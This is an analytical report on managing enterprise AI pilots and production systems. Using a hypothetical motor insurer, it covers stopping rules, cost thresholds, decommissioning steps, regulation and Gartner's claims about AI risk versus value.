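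Staw's explanation was that people try to justify their earlier choice. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, tested another explanation, that early optimism distorts how people read later news. They asked 142 business students and managers to consider investing $2.5 million in a new truck valve. Two simulated years later, market share was far below forecast because of a production fault that nobody could fix. The analyst's report showed that the company would be better off withdrawing the valve and selling the equipment. Of the 130 people who had favoured the launch, 68 (52%) still chose to continue.

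Participants who were more optimistic at the start judged the same bad figures more favorably. Participants also began to give less weight to whatever had gone badly. Some had only given an anonymous opinion and had not made the launch decision, but they also carried on if they had liked the valve at the start.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that responsibility for the first decision isn't the main cause of escalation, but their data support a weaker claim. In their regression, people who had made the first decision still had about 2.2 times the odds of continuing after controlling for beliefs. The 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 6.2, which is too wide to establish or rule out an effect of responsibility. The safest reading is that early enthusiasm can cause escalation on its own and responsibility may add to it. At the insurer, a manager who loved the supplier's demonstration would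 be a poor judge of the pilot even if somebody else had signed the contract.

### Experiments with stopping rules

In 1997, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested remedies with senior executives, using a similar product launch. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that between 45% and 100% of the executives continued with the failing product, depending on the conditions. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop.

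The 1997 paper *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* compares five decision aids. Better information did not help much, and neither did asking executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own, which some later ignored. The two most effective methods were committing to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop, with the new person doing slightly better. No method got the executives to stop as often as the control group, in which 27 of 41 stopped.

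So it matters who writes the rule as well as when they write it. Nickel and colleagues list two 2024 experiments with a similar pattern. People escalated their commitment most to goals they had set themselves, less to goals others had assigned them, and least to goals they had inherited.

The evidence for changing the decision maker is less clear outside business schools. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) asked 123 employees of an engineering firm about a sales campaign that had used $60,000 of its $100,000 budget and would probably fail. They could keep the remaining $40,000 or risk it on a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000, a gamble worth only $20,000 on average. The results supported replacing the person responsible only under some conditions. Reassuring people that the original decision had been sensible did not make them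 more willing to stop.

AI projects may well be subject to the same bias. Schmidt and Calantone gave managers a series of go/no-go decisions on either an innovative product or a more ordinary one in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, and the managers were more reluctant to drop the innovative one. *Cutting Your Losses*, a management article on troubled projects, describes escalation as particularly common in sophisticated projects with a large IT component.

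The experiments are simpler than a real pilot, though. Meyer (2012) points out in *Early termination of failing projects* that they usually consist of a short written story about a simple project at one moment. The valve participants also read in a report that stopping was worth more, whereas a CIO has patchy data and a supplier promising a better version. That probably leaves more room for optimism, but it also means continuing is sometimes right. The ranking of the remedies is therefore more likely to apply to AI than the exact percentages are.

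### Stage gates

Many companies already have a procedure for stopping new products. In the stage-gate method, which the product-development researcher Robert Cooper popularized, a project goes through stages separated by "gates". At each gate, senior managers judge the project against agreed criteria and decide whether to fund the next stage or end the project.

For each idea, the insurer might first test an AI system on old claims for £20,000, then run a pilot for £80,000, and only then pay £300,000 for a year in production. If it tests ten ideas, pilots five of them and puts three into production, it spends £1.5 million. Putting all ten straight into production would cost £3 million.

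Cooper recommends that managers act as soon as they see a "red flag", such as a missed milestone or a drop in technical feasibility, rather than wait for the next gate.

If the same committee meets at every gate, it may keep funding a failing pilot. *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* (2001) used a version of Staw's case and found that three-person groups gave more money to a failing course of action than individuals did. The difference appeared only after repeated decisions, which a gate committee makes by design. A committee therefore needs written criteria at least as much as a single manager does.

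### The parts of a pilot rule

A pilot rule should start with the measure of value, though Gross reports that two-thirds of senior business executives say their organisation struggles to measure the return on AI. The insurer could measure minutes per claim, including the time handlers spend correcting the assistant's drafts, and require that errors don't increase. Choosing the measure early guards against the shift in priorities that occurred in the valve experiment. Otherwise, if the pilot saved less time than hoped, the insurer's managers might decide that its purpose had been to make handlers happier.

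The insurer also needs a baseline. Claims in an icy January differ from claims in May, so comparing handlers with their own earlier times could mislead. The insurer could instead find 40 volunteers and randomly choose 20 to get the assistant, while the other 20 work as usual in the same months. Both groups would then consist of people who like new software, although their reluctant colleagues may save less time with the assistant.

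The threshold should follow from costs. If a handler's time costs 50p a minute and the assistant costs £2 per claim, including running costs and upkeep, the assistant must save 4 minutes per claim to pay for itself, or about 15% of a 27-minute claim. At a million claims a year, each minute per claim above or below that threshold is worth £500,000 a year to the insurer.

A deadline, here three months, makes sure that somebody looks at the result. Doerflinger et al. (2017) ran three experiments, one on a standard escalation task and two based on poker. People who had planned to deliberate at a critical point were less likely to stick with a failing course. Their plan did not commit them to stopping, so a fixed review date may help even when the threshold is vague.

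The spending cap should include staff time, which can cost more than the software. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research on IT projects in which escalation was best explained by a "completion effect", where managers replace the goal of making money with the goal of finishing. A cap of £80,000 would force the insurer's team to ask for more money before carrying on. The decision should then depend on whether the remaining work is worth its remaining cost, because the £80,000 has already been spent.

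Some events should end the trial at once, however much time the assistant saves. For example, the assistant might send one customer's medical details to another, or invent a policy exclusion that leads a handler to refuse a valid claim. The rule should list these events and who can switch the assistant off the same day.

A pilot can have no serious incidents even if the system would cause many at full scale. If none occur in *n* independent claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The 20 handlers would process roughly 12,500 claims in three months, so the rate could be as high as 0.024%, or 240 serious incidents a year at a volume of a million claims.

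The rule should also name the person who decides. The 1997 experiments support choosing somebody new, and the valve study suggests that this person should not have formed an early opinion of the project. The insurer's finance director might qualify, unless he or she attended the supplier's demonstration. Outsiders know less about the work, and may stop good projects because they would be blamed for a failure but get no credit for a success. The CIO should therefore present the evidence, and the finance director should apply a threshold that both accepted at the start.

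### An inconclusive result

Suppose the pilot shows an average saving of 2.5 minutes per claim, with a standard error of 1 minute. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate from the true value. The 95% interval is

2.5 ± 1.96 × 1,

or about 0.5 to 4.5 minutes.

The CIO can accurately tell the board that the assistant saves time, because the interval excludes zero, and that the pilot has not ruled out the 4-minute target. The finance director can also accurately reply that the best estimate implies a loss of £750,000 a year. If the rule is only that the assistant "must save 4 minutes", both can claim that it supports their position.

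A more precise rule settles the argument, but it matters which rule the company chooses. The table compares four possible rules for moving a pilot to production. The last two columns assume the same standard error of 1 minute.

| Move to production if | Decision at 2.5 minutes | Chance of approving an assistant that really saves 2 minutes | Chance of rejecting an assistant that really saves 6 minutes |
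|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is at least 4 minutes | No | 2% | 2% |
| The interval includes or exceeds 4 minutes | Yes | 48% | Almost 0% |
| The whole interval is above 4 minutes | No | Almost 0% | 48% |
| The whole interval is above zero | Yes | 52% | Almost 0% |

Gartner's 90-day deadline for demonstrating business value is similar to the third rule, if "demonstrating" means statistical proof. In a pilot of this size, requiring that proof would lead the insurer to reject almost half of the assistants that save 6 minutes, each worth £1 million a year. The fourth rule would lead it to approve about half of the assistants that lose £1 million a year, but is probably the most tempting because "a statistically significant time saving" sounds like success.

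On the actual result, the insurer would gain about £250,000 a year from full use at the top of the interval and lose about £1.75 million at the bottom, so it should not move the assistant to production on this evidence. It could still pay for one more test, but the rule should specify in advance whether a result in this range leads to that test or to stopping. Otherwise, the people who like the project will decide after seeing the numbers.

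More time with the same handlers may not help much. If the uncertainty comes mainly from differences between handlers, halving the standard error takes about four times as many people, or 160 instead of 40. If the estimate stayed at 2.5 minutes, the interval would then be about 1.5 to 3.5 minutes, which excludes the target.

### Projects that would have paid off later

The main objection to strict rules is that they can end good projects. This objection is especially serious for AI because models can improve a lot within months. An assistant that saves 2.5 minutes in March might save 6 in September with a new model and no other change.

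In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) built a simulation in which managers invest past the point where benefits equal costs without making any error in their decisions. Overspending alone is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Companies also notice more easily when they have continued a bad project than when they have ended a good one too early. The bad project keeps producing bills, but a company finds out that it stopped a good one only if a competitor succeeds with something similar. Nickel and colleagues note that this makes wrongly stopped projects hard to count.

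Wrongly stopping or continuing a project can also affect the next decision. In two experiments with 302 participants in total, Nickel and colleagues compared innovation managers who had wrongly continued a project with others who had wrongly stopped one. Among managers strongly focused on gains, having wrongly stopped a project increased their fear of regretting another stop, which made them more likely to keep a failing project. Having wrongly continued one had the opposite effect, mainly among managers less concerned with avoiding losses. A rule that ends a promising project may therefore make some managers more reluctant to stop a failing one later.

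One response is to allow a single extension with its own deadline and budget. This suits a pilot whose result is too imprecise, since it provides more data about the same system. The limit matters because repeated tests make a weak project more likely to pass by chance. An assistant whose true saving is 3 minutes has a 16% chance of showing at least 4 in one trial with a standard error of 1 minute. If the insurer runs up to two separate trials and accepts the first success, the chance is 29%, and with up to five it is 58%. Pooling the data from all the trials, instead of counting only the best one, would reduce this problem.

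The other reply is to stop the pilot and schedule a retest. The insurer could keep 500 old claims with their correct decisions and run each major new model on them. If the drafts improved enough, it would start a new pilot with a new deadline. This is usually better when the model is too weak, because the insurer can benefit from progress without keeping a project team waiting for it. However, the retest would measure only the drafts' accuracy, not how many minutes handlers save, and the insurer would have to train its handlers again.

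The running losses from a small pilot are modest. If the assistant saves 2.5 minutes per claim, it loses 75p on each one, or £37,500 a year for 20 handlers. The project team probably costs several times as much and could be working on something better. The retest is therefore cheaper than an open-ended pilot, even for an insurer that is optimistic about the next model.

The insurer should also update the costs when it retests. If the assistant's price fell from £2 to £1 per claim, the break-even point would fall to 2 minutes, and the original saving of 2.5 minutes would be enough. The insurer should use a price the supplier has offered, because managers could use a forecast to lower the threshold whenever a project missed it.

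Handlers may save little time with the model because they are personally answerable for each decision and read the whole file anyway. If so, neither a larger trial nor a better model would help. The trial would only measure the small saving more precisely, and handlers would still have to check the better model's drafts. The insurer would have to change how handlers check claims before another pilot was worth running.

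## When should an AI system already in use be shut down?

A company should withdraw an AI system that costs more than it brings in, unless a cheaper version or a narrower use would fix the problem. If the system may seriously harm people, the company should suspend it at once. Only 17% of the CIOs in Gartner's survey have guidelines for abandoning low-value AI in production.

### What changes after deployment

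When the motor insurer ends a three-month pilot, 20 handlers go back to a way of working they still remember. Going back is much harder after two years in production, because experienced handlers have left, new ones have only ever worked with the assistant, and other systems may use its output. The fraud team, for example, might rely on tags the assistant adds to each claim, without the CIO knowing.

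The system also changes when suppliers retire old AI models, sometimes with only a few months' notice. The replacement may be better on average but worse on certain claims, so the insurer has to test it and rewrite instructions that suited the old model. This takes longer if the insurer took shortcuts to build the system quickly. Programmers call the resulting extra work technical debt. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Gartner Identifies Critical GenAI Blind Spots That CIOs Must Urgently Address* (2025) relays a forecast that by 2030 half of enterprises will face delayed AI upgrades or rising maintenance costs because of unmanaged debt of this kind.

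Accuracy can fall even if the model stays the same, perhaps because the insurer has reworded its policies or a hailstorm brings damage that was rare in the pilot. Regular testing helps to catch this. Organisations that regularly audit their AI systems are over three times more likely to get high value from generative AI, according to a Gartner survey covered in APMdigest's *Gartner: Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value*. As with stopping rules, it's unclear whether the audits or the value came first, since companies with valuable systems have more reason to audit them.

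### Costs that depend on use

Companies often pay a fixed fee per user for ordinary software. But suppliers of AI models commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text, so a long email costs more to process than a short one. This is why Mullery calls AI costs "probabilistic". She adds in Gibson's October article that many organisations still fund and govern AI with methods designed for cloud services and subscription software.

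The run-time cost is one part of the total cost of ownership, which is everything a company spends on a system over its life, including installation, checking, maintenance and removal. In Gartner's survey, 51% of CIOs expect AI to raise this total, and 58% report growing pressure to deliver savings. According to Torres, the pressure concerns earlier AI investments, so it falls on systems that companies have already bought. Mullery told CIO Dive that the pressure comes from chief executives, boards and other leaders.

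The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an AI system can raise the IT department's bill while cutting another department's wage costs by more. A CIO who sees only the bill may withdraw a profitable system. Claims managers may also defend a system that loses money if they see only the time it saves. In Gibson's November article, Moyer similarly says that different departments see different versions of the same AI initiative.

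Many organisations would struggle to enforce a cost limit. Gartner (2026) surveyed 353 leaders of data and AI teams in November and December 2025 and found that only 44% of organisations had adopted financial guardrails or "FinOps" (tracking and controlling spending that varies with use) for AI. Only one in five of these leaders was concerned that uncertain costs would limit the value of AI.

### How a profitable system starts losing money

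Suppose the insurer also uses AI to draft replies to 50,000 customer emails a month. Each draft saves £3.00 of labour, needs £1.00 of checking and costs £0.80 to run. The gain per email is

3.00 − 1.00 − 0.80 = £1.20,

or £60,000 a month.

The insurer then upgrades to an agent that looks up the policy, checks the payment history and reviews its own draft. If the extra steps triple the run-time cost to £2.40 per email and save no more labour, the insurer loses £0.40 on each one. The monthly gain of £60,000 becomes a loss of £20,000. Staff may not notice, because the replies are at least as good as before.

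A tripling of run-time cost is modest by Gartner's estimates. Gartner (2026) says giving a task to a reasoning agent costs the provider at least five times as much as a basic chatbot exchange. It also forecasts that the cost of running the models behind each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. The email system breaks even at a run-time cost of £2.00, which is 2.5 times its current cost, so a fivefold increase would make it lose money. These figures are for providers' costs, though, and a provider may absorb some of the increase to keep its customers, at least until their contracts come up for renewal.

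Costs can also rise without an upgrade. Suppose 90% of emails in the original system were ordinary and cost 40p each to process, while 10% were complicated and cost £4.40 each, giving an average of 80p. If the complicated share rose to 40%, the average would be £2.00 and the whole gain would disappear, even though the supplier had not changed its prices.

A probabilistic system can still have a fairly predictable monthly bill. With 50,000 independent emails and this mix of costs, chance would typically move the month's average cost per email by about half a penny. If the average rises by 20p, something has changed in the emails or in the system, and the insurer should find out what.

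### The claim that success costs 18 times more

Martins quotes Plummer as saying in Barcelona that success with AI costs 18 times more than it did two years ago. The quote doesn't include which costs the figure covers or how Gartner calculated it. If it covers everything a company spends on a project, it is probably far too high.

Gartner's market forecasts suggest a much smaller increase in the cost of each success. Gartner (2026) expected worldwide spending on generative AI models to grow 117% in 2026. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply spending by about 4.7 (2.17²). For the cost of each success to rise 18-fold, the number of successful projects would then have to fall by about three-quarters. But Gartner says that AI use cases have accelerated over the past two years and that one in five succeeds, the same as last year.

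A fall in the success rate since 2024 couldn't explain the figure by itself either. Even if every project had succeeded in 2024 and only one in five did now, each success would be only five times as expensive. The cost of each project would still have to be 3.6 times what it was in 2024.

The claim is easier to believe if it covers only the cost of running models at a company that has moved from chatbots to agents. If each task costs five times as much and staff give the system 3.6 times as many tasks, the bill is 18 times as high. But the company is also getting more work done, so the two bills don't cover the same amount of work. Plummer blamed "AI inflation", which suggests rising prices, whereas Gartner's August forecast describes falling model prices and agents that use far more tokens.

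### A threshold, a period and an owner

The insurer could adopt a rule that if the email system's average gain per email is below zero for two months in a row, the finance director must have the system changed or withdrawn within 30 days.

To apply the threshold, the insurer needs to know how much labour the system saves, which becomes harder to measure once nobody works without it. The insurer could randomly send 5% of emails to staff without a draft and compare how long they take with and without one. While the system is profitable, this test would give up a gain of £1.20 on each of 2,500 emails a month, or £3,000 in total. It would also keep some staff in practice, which helps if the insurer ever has to switch the system off.

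The right waiting period depends on how fast the system can lose money. At £20,000 a month, waiting for two bad quarters would cost £120,000 before anyone had to act. Under the two-month rule, the loss would be about £60,000, including the 30 days to make the change. A shorter period would save more but might lead the insurer to shut down a good system because of one storm. The insurer also needs a daily spending limit that pauses the agent automatically, since an agent stuck in a loop could run up a large bill over a weekend.

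The finance director is a reasonable owner because both the wage savings and the AI bill appear in the company's accounts. It also helps if the owner did not champion the system, given the research on escalation of commitment. But 84% of chief financial officers struggle to measure the return on AI, according to Gartner's *The New AI Challenge Isn't Adoption. It's AI Spend* (2026). The finance director would need to get the cost per email from the CIO and the time saved from the head of customer service.

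Gartner would give decisions about shutting down AI systems to its "Flywheel governor", which Moyer calls a "virtual organisation". A central body could make sure that every department calculates gains in the same way. For a single system, though, one named person is probably better than a committee, because a committee can put off an awkward decision.

### Changing the system instead

Withdrawing the email agent would stop the £20,000 monthly loss, but other changes could produce a gain. Gartner advises companies to match the model to the difficulty of the task, and says they run nearly all their AI on the most expensive models, even where cheaper ones would do.

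In the original email system, each complicated email cost £4.40 to process and saved only £2.00 of labour after checking, a loss of £2.40. The gain of £1.60 on each ordinary email hid this loss. The table assumes that the agent triples the cost of both kinds of email and that both save the same amount of labour.

| Decision | Monthly result |
|---|---|
| Keep the agent for all emails | £20,000 loss |
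| Withdraw the AI completely | £0 |
| Keep the agent for ordinary emails only | £36,000 gain |
| Return to the original system for all emails | £60,000 gain |
| Return to the original system for ordinary emails only | £72,000 gain |

The last two options are available only if the supplier still offers the old model. The narrower uses also require an inexpensive way to recognise complicated emails before the AI processes them. Complicated emails probably take staff longer to answer, so the AI may save more on them than assumed in the table. The insurer should measure those savings before excluding these emails.

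An expensive agent can also justify its cost by saving more labour. It would break even if it saved another 40p of labour per email, or 48 seconds at 50p a minute. To match the original system's gain, it would have to save another £1.60, or a little over three minutes. A large bill alone is a poor reason to stop, since Gartner's article on AI spending reports that organisations getting high value from AI plan to spend 5.6 times more on AI and its foundations than those getting low value.

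Shutting down a system also costs money. The email system saves six minutes of work per email but adds two minutes of checking, so replacing it with staff would take about 3,300 hours of work a month, or roughly 24 full-time employees. If those people have left and each replacement costs £5,000 to recruit and train, the insurer must spend £120,000 to avoid losing £20,000 a month. Recovering that money would take six months, so waiting may be better if a cheaper model is due in three.

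Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. The forecast may be wrong, and Gartner sells advice on workforce planning, but companies still have reason to estimate the cost of rehiring before they cut jobs.

### Steps in a shutdown

The insurer should first find out what depends on the system. Documentation is often incomplete, so the insurer could switch the system off in one office for a day and see who reports problems. It then needs a fallback process for each use that sets out who will answer the emails, what instructions they will follow and how many emails they can handle. An AI agent may have unfinished work, such as a refund it has promised but not yet ordered, so the insurer should stop giving it new tasks and pass the open ones to staff before turning it off.

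The email agent has accounts and passwords for the policy database and perhaps the payment system. The insurer should cancel these next, because a thief could use them unnoticed if they stay active after the agent is shut down. It should also retrieve any data it needs from the supplier and have the supplier delete the rest. European data-protection law already requires contracts with such suppliers to provide for the return or deletion of personal data when the service ends.

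After a shutdown, staff who liked the tool may turn to unauthorised ones, for example by pasting customers' emails into a personal chatbot account. Insurance-Canada.ca also reports Gartner's forecast that by 2030 more than 40% of enterprises will have security or compliance incidents linked to unauthorised AI tools. An approved alternative, even a basic one, would reduce the temptation to use them.

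The contract affects the timing. Suppose the insurer has promised the supplier at least £60,000 a month for another six months. If it switches the agent off now, it loses £60,000 a month, but if it keeps using the agent, its net loss is £20,000 a month. The insurer should give notice at once but keep using the agent until the commitment ends. This applies only when the system's sole problem is that it loses money. If the agent were sending customers each other's medical details, the insurer should turn it off that day and keep paying the £60,000 a month.

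Finally, the insurer should keep records of which version was in use and when, what it drafted, who approved the replies, and why the insurer stopped using it. The insurer may need these records if a customer disputes a refused claim two years later. They would also help it judge whether a new model has fixed the old problem. Keeping them must not conflict with deleting personal data, so the insurer should decide in advance what to keep and for how long.

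### The NIST framework and the EU AI Act

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It advises them to assign responsibility for replacing, disengaging or deactivating systems whose performance or outcomes do not match their intended use. It also recommends procedures for retiring systems safely, and post-deployment monitoring plans that cover appeals, incident response and decommissioning. It says development and deployment should stop safely where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, until the organisation can manage the risk.

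The framework contains no numerical thresholds, so the insurer would still have to set its own. It is also mainly about risk. An email agent that writes accurate replies but loses 40p on each one might still meet its intended use.

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on "deployers", organisations that use an AI system in their work, but most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Motor claims aren't classed as high-risk. If the insurer also sold health insurance in the EU, those duties would apply to an AI system that set individual customers' premiums.

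Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them.

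These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company that buys a system now may well still be using it on those dates, so it makes sense to negotiate the right to suspend the system and access its logs in the original contract.

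### Do better companies keep their systems longer?

In a survey, Gartner (2025) found that organisations with high AI maturity were more likely than those with low maturity to keep AI projects running for three years (45% against 20%), which might seem to conflict with stopping rules. Gartner measured maturity with seven questions, rating each area from level 1 ("planning/beginning") to level 5 ("leadership"). High-maturity organisations averaged 4.2 to 4.5, and low-maturity ones averaged 1.6 to 2.2.

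A company that readily stops bad AI projects could also have longer-lived systems, if it stops most of the bad ones before they reach production. Suppose two companies each pilot 20 ideas, of which four are good, in line with Gartner's success rate of one in five, and both eventually stop all 16 bad ones. The first company stops 12 of them at the pilot stage, puts the other eight projects into production and later withdraws the four bad ones, so half of its production systems last. The second puts all 20 into production and later withdraws 16, so only 20% last.

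A third company might put all 20 into production and never withdraw any, so even the 16 bad ones would last. Long-lasting systems alone are therefore not evidence that a company chooses well, because it may be failing to withdraw bad ones. The published results don't include how many systems companies withdrew or why.

Other answers in the survey suggest that good selection is a more plausible explanation than neglect. In high-maturity organisations, 63% of leaders said they analyse financial risk, calculate returns and measure the effect on customers, which gives them much of the information they need to decide when to stop a system. Trust may also play a part, because a system that people use is more likely to be worth keeping. Business units trust new AI systems and are ready to use them in 57% of high-maturity organisations, compared with 14% of low-maturity ones. But trust can also keep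 a bad system in use if staff stop checking its work.

The late-2024 survey is a poor guide to how long today's AI agents should stay in use. Systems that had run for three years by then predated ChatGPT. Many were probably older kinds of AI, such as models that forecast demand or flag suspicious payments, which usually cost little each time they run. An agent whose running costs can triple after an upgrade needs more frequent review than those systems did.

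## Is AI risk growing faster than AI value, as Gartner says?

CIOs tell Gartner that AI risk is growing faster than AI value in their companies, but none of the figures Gartner published with this claim measures how fast either is growing. The claim may well be true, but a company can gain more from AI each year even while risk grows faster than value, so the comparison is a poor guide to whether the company should slow down.

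### The figures behind the claim

Gibson's articles on the Orlando and Barcelona announcements don't give the percentage of CIOs who hold this view, but they include four figures that Gartner's analysts presented alongside it.

| Result | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| See some positive value from AI | 58% | More than 1,000 heads of business functions |
| Expect to deploy AI agents within 12 months | 71% | More than 2,000 CIOs and technology executives |
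| Have governance capabilities for AI agents | 21% | The same survey |
| Align technology risk with business risk | 25% | 303 CIOs and managers of IT risk |

Each figure comes from a single survey, so none can show growth. One news account, *Establish 'AI Central Bank' to align value with risk at work* (Tilo, 2026), makes the first figure look like growth by saying that 58% of leaders are seeing "more positive value", while Gibson quotes Plummer as saying "some positive value". Martins describes the same 58% as having a positive return on investment, which is a different claim, because an assistant can be of some value and still cost more than it saves.

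Moyer's main argument is that 71% of organisations have deployed AI agents or plan to, but only 21% have governance for them, which she says makes it difficult to create value faster than AI creates risk. But the 71% includes the 34% who only plan to deploy agents and still have time to set up governance first. It is fairer to compare the 21% with the 37% who already have agents. Even if every organisation with governance is in that group, at least 16% of all organisations (about 320 respondents) are using agents without it, or at least 43% of those with agents. Many companies therefore do have a problem, though the figures don't show how much money it has cost them or whether it is getting worse.

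The 25% figure has a margin of error of about five points, if the 303 people were a random sample. For the motor insurer, technology risk would include the chance that its claims agent fails or a thief takes control of it. Business risk would include the resulting refunds, fines and lost customers. Aligning the two presumably means that the CIO and the head of claims agree on what such a failure would cost and choose precautions to match. A company that has never done this can hardly know whether its AI risk is growing faster than its AI value, so the 25% figure is some reason to doubt the claim it is meant to support.

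CIOs may also see more of the risk than the value, because they have to explain data leaks to the board while the savings show up in other departments' budgets.

### What counts as AI risk

In an October article on expanding AI, Gartner divides the risks into cost, cybersecurity and trustworthiness, and describes runaway costs as the most immediate. Treating cost as a risk makes it easy to count the same money twice. When the run-time cost of the insurer's email agent tripled, the company was £80,000 a month worse off. A CIO could report that loss as lower value, higher risk or both.

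AI is trustworthy if a company can rely on what it does and knows who is responsible for it. At the insurer, an agent that refuses valid claims because it misreads an exclusion would be a trustworthiness problem.

Cybersecurity is the risk most likely to be growing very fast. Gartner writes that major platforms are reporting nearly 500% more vulnerabilities, or almost six times as many as before. Suppose the insurer's engineers can fix 100 software flaws a month and usually learn of 80. If they start learning of 480, the backlog grows by 380 a month. *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a backlog like this could leave sensitive data exposed for longer. But six times as many reports doesn't mean six times the risk, because many of the flaws may be old, and finding one makes the insurer safer if it fixes the flaw before an attacker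 uses it.

An insurer that used no AI would face this danger too, because attackers can use AI to search its software for flaws.

### What executives fear

For the third quarter of 2026, Gartner asked 308 enterprise risk managers, auditors and senior executives about emerging risks and ranked the risks by a composite score. Four of the top five involve AI, but using less AI would clearly reduce only one of them.

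| Rank | Risk | Would the company reduce it by using less AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI discovery of cyber vulnerabilities | Mostly no, because attackers would still use AI |
| 2 | Geopolitical energy supply shocks | No |
| 3 | AI strategy miscalculation | Yes |
| 4 | AI-driven competitive displacement | No, it would probably increase |
| 5 | AI workforce preparedness gap | Partly |

*Gartner warns of new AI-related risks* (Gibson, 2026) defines AI strategy miscalculation as investing too aggressively, choosing unsuitable uses or starting before the organisation is ready. For example, the insurer might dismiss 100 claims handlers because it expects an agent to do their work by June, and then find that the agent can't. Competitive displacement means falling behind companies that use AI better. Fear of displacement can lead to miscalculation, because a board that sees a rival launch an agent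 may approve one before anybody has tested it.

The ranking shows what worries these people, which may differ from what will cost their companies most. It also gives little evidence about whether risk is growing. Miscalculation and displacement entered the ranking for the first time, but that could be because Gartner had not offered them as answers before. The top two risks were the same as in the previous quarter. In August, IT-Online quoted the Gartner analyst Kevin Mercado as saying that AI-driven discovery of flaws was making it harder for traditional risk management to keep pace.

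Most companies record AI in their risk registers. Pogorelec reports that in a 2025 Gartner survey of 225 senior risk and assurance leaders, 54% said their organisations list AI both as its own entry and within other entries. Another 23% list it only as its own entry, down from 36% in 2024. Listing it both ways makes sense, since an AI agent's mistaken payments are a fraud problem as well as an AI problem. But it makes total AI risk harder to add up without double counting, and a company needs that total to tell how fast the risk is growing.

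### When faster-growing risk is still worth taking

Suppose AI brings the insurer £5 million of value this year, after running costs, and the expected loss from AI is £1 million. The expected loss is the sum of each possible failure's cost multiplied by its probability. Next year, the value rises to £6 million and the expected loss to £2 million. Risk has grown by 100% and value by 20%, but the net gain is still £4 million.

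In general, if value is *V* and grows at the rate *g*, while expected loss is *L* and grows at the rate *h*, the net gain falls only if

*hL* > *gV*, or equivalently *h*/*g* > *V*/*L*.

The insurer's value is five times its expected loss, so risk can grow up to five times as fast as value before the net gain falls. If value had risen by 40% to £7 million and expected loss by 50% to £1.5 million, the net gain would have increased from £4 million to £5.5 million even though risk grew faster than value.

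Risk can grow faster than value in percentage terms indefinitely without reducing the net gain. If value starts £4 million above risk and both rise by £1 million a year, risk always has the larger percentage increase because it started lower, but the net gain stays at £4 million. This is likely to be common with new technology, since a company that has just launched its first agent starts with almost no AI risk.

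Gartner is worried about compounding, where growth builds on earlier growth, and the percentages do matter for that. The table shows what happens if value keeps growing by 20% a year and expected loss keeps doubling.

| Year | Value | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5.0 million | £1.0 million | £4.0 million |
| 2 | £6.0 million | £2.0 million | £4.0 million |
| 3 | £7.2 million | £4.0 million | £3.2 million |
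| 4 | £8.6 million | £8.0 million | £0.6 million |
| 5 | £10.4 million | £16.0 million | £5.6 million loss |

A CIO who looked only at the net gain would see nothing wrong in the second year, so the insurer should look at what each expansion adds. The second year's expansion added £1 million of value and £1 million of expected loss, so it gained nothing, and the third year's would lose £800,000. The insurer could therefore stop expanding after the first year and keep the systems it already has. However, few risks double every year for long, especially if the company reacts.

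### A rare, very large loss

The expected loss of £2 million in the second year could come from thousands of small mistaken payments that cost about the same every year. It could also be a 1% chance of losing £200 million, for instance because the agent exposes every customer's records. The average is the same, but if the insurer has £150 million of capital, the large loss would bankrupt it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such loss is

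1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

In the other 90% of cases, the insurer would have ten good years, and each year its CIO could truthfully tell Gartner that AI was a great success.

Such a small probability is also very hard to estimate. If the true chance is 3% a year, the expected loss is £6 million, which cancels out all the value. Experience won't quickly show which figure is right, because the chance of going ten years without a disaster is 90% if the yearly chance is 1% and 74% if it is 3%. So CIOs' impressions of how fast risk is growing are least reliable for rare disasters, which matter most.

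A company can often limit a loss without knowing its probability. Suppose the insurer restricts the agent to a tenth of the customer records, which reduces the worst loss to £20 million and leaves its probability at 1%. The expected loss falls to £200,000. Even if the restriction costs £500,000 of value a year, the net gain rises from £4 million to £5.3 million, and the insurer would survive the worst case. If it cost £3 million a year, the net gain would fall to £2.8 million, but the insurer might still choose the restriction to avoid bankruptcy.

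### The Value-Risk Flywheel

In business writing, a flywheel is growth that feeds itself. Gartner's Value-Risk Flywheel is a diagram of how value and risk each compound in a company. In Gibson's October article, Plummer says two forces shape it: momentum, which speeds outcomes up, and drag, which slows them down. Either force can be good or bad.

Gartner's example of good momentum is software development. AI now writes a significant share of production code, which frees developers from the drag of manual coding and gives them time for rapid prototyping and product design. Gartner says value can compound faster than risk in this case, so its general claim that risk grows faster than value has at least one exception. Plummer's brakes, such as limits on access to models, are good drag. Martins reports that Gartner's analysts consider careless AI consumption the biggest drag on AI momentum, and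 this is clearly bad drag. For the insurer, bad momentum might mean that five departments launch agents in a month and nobody checks what data the agents can reach.

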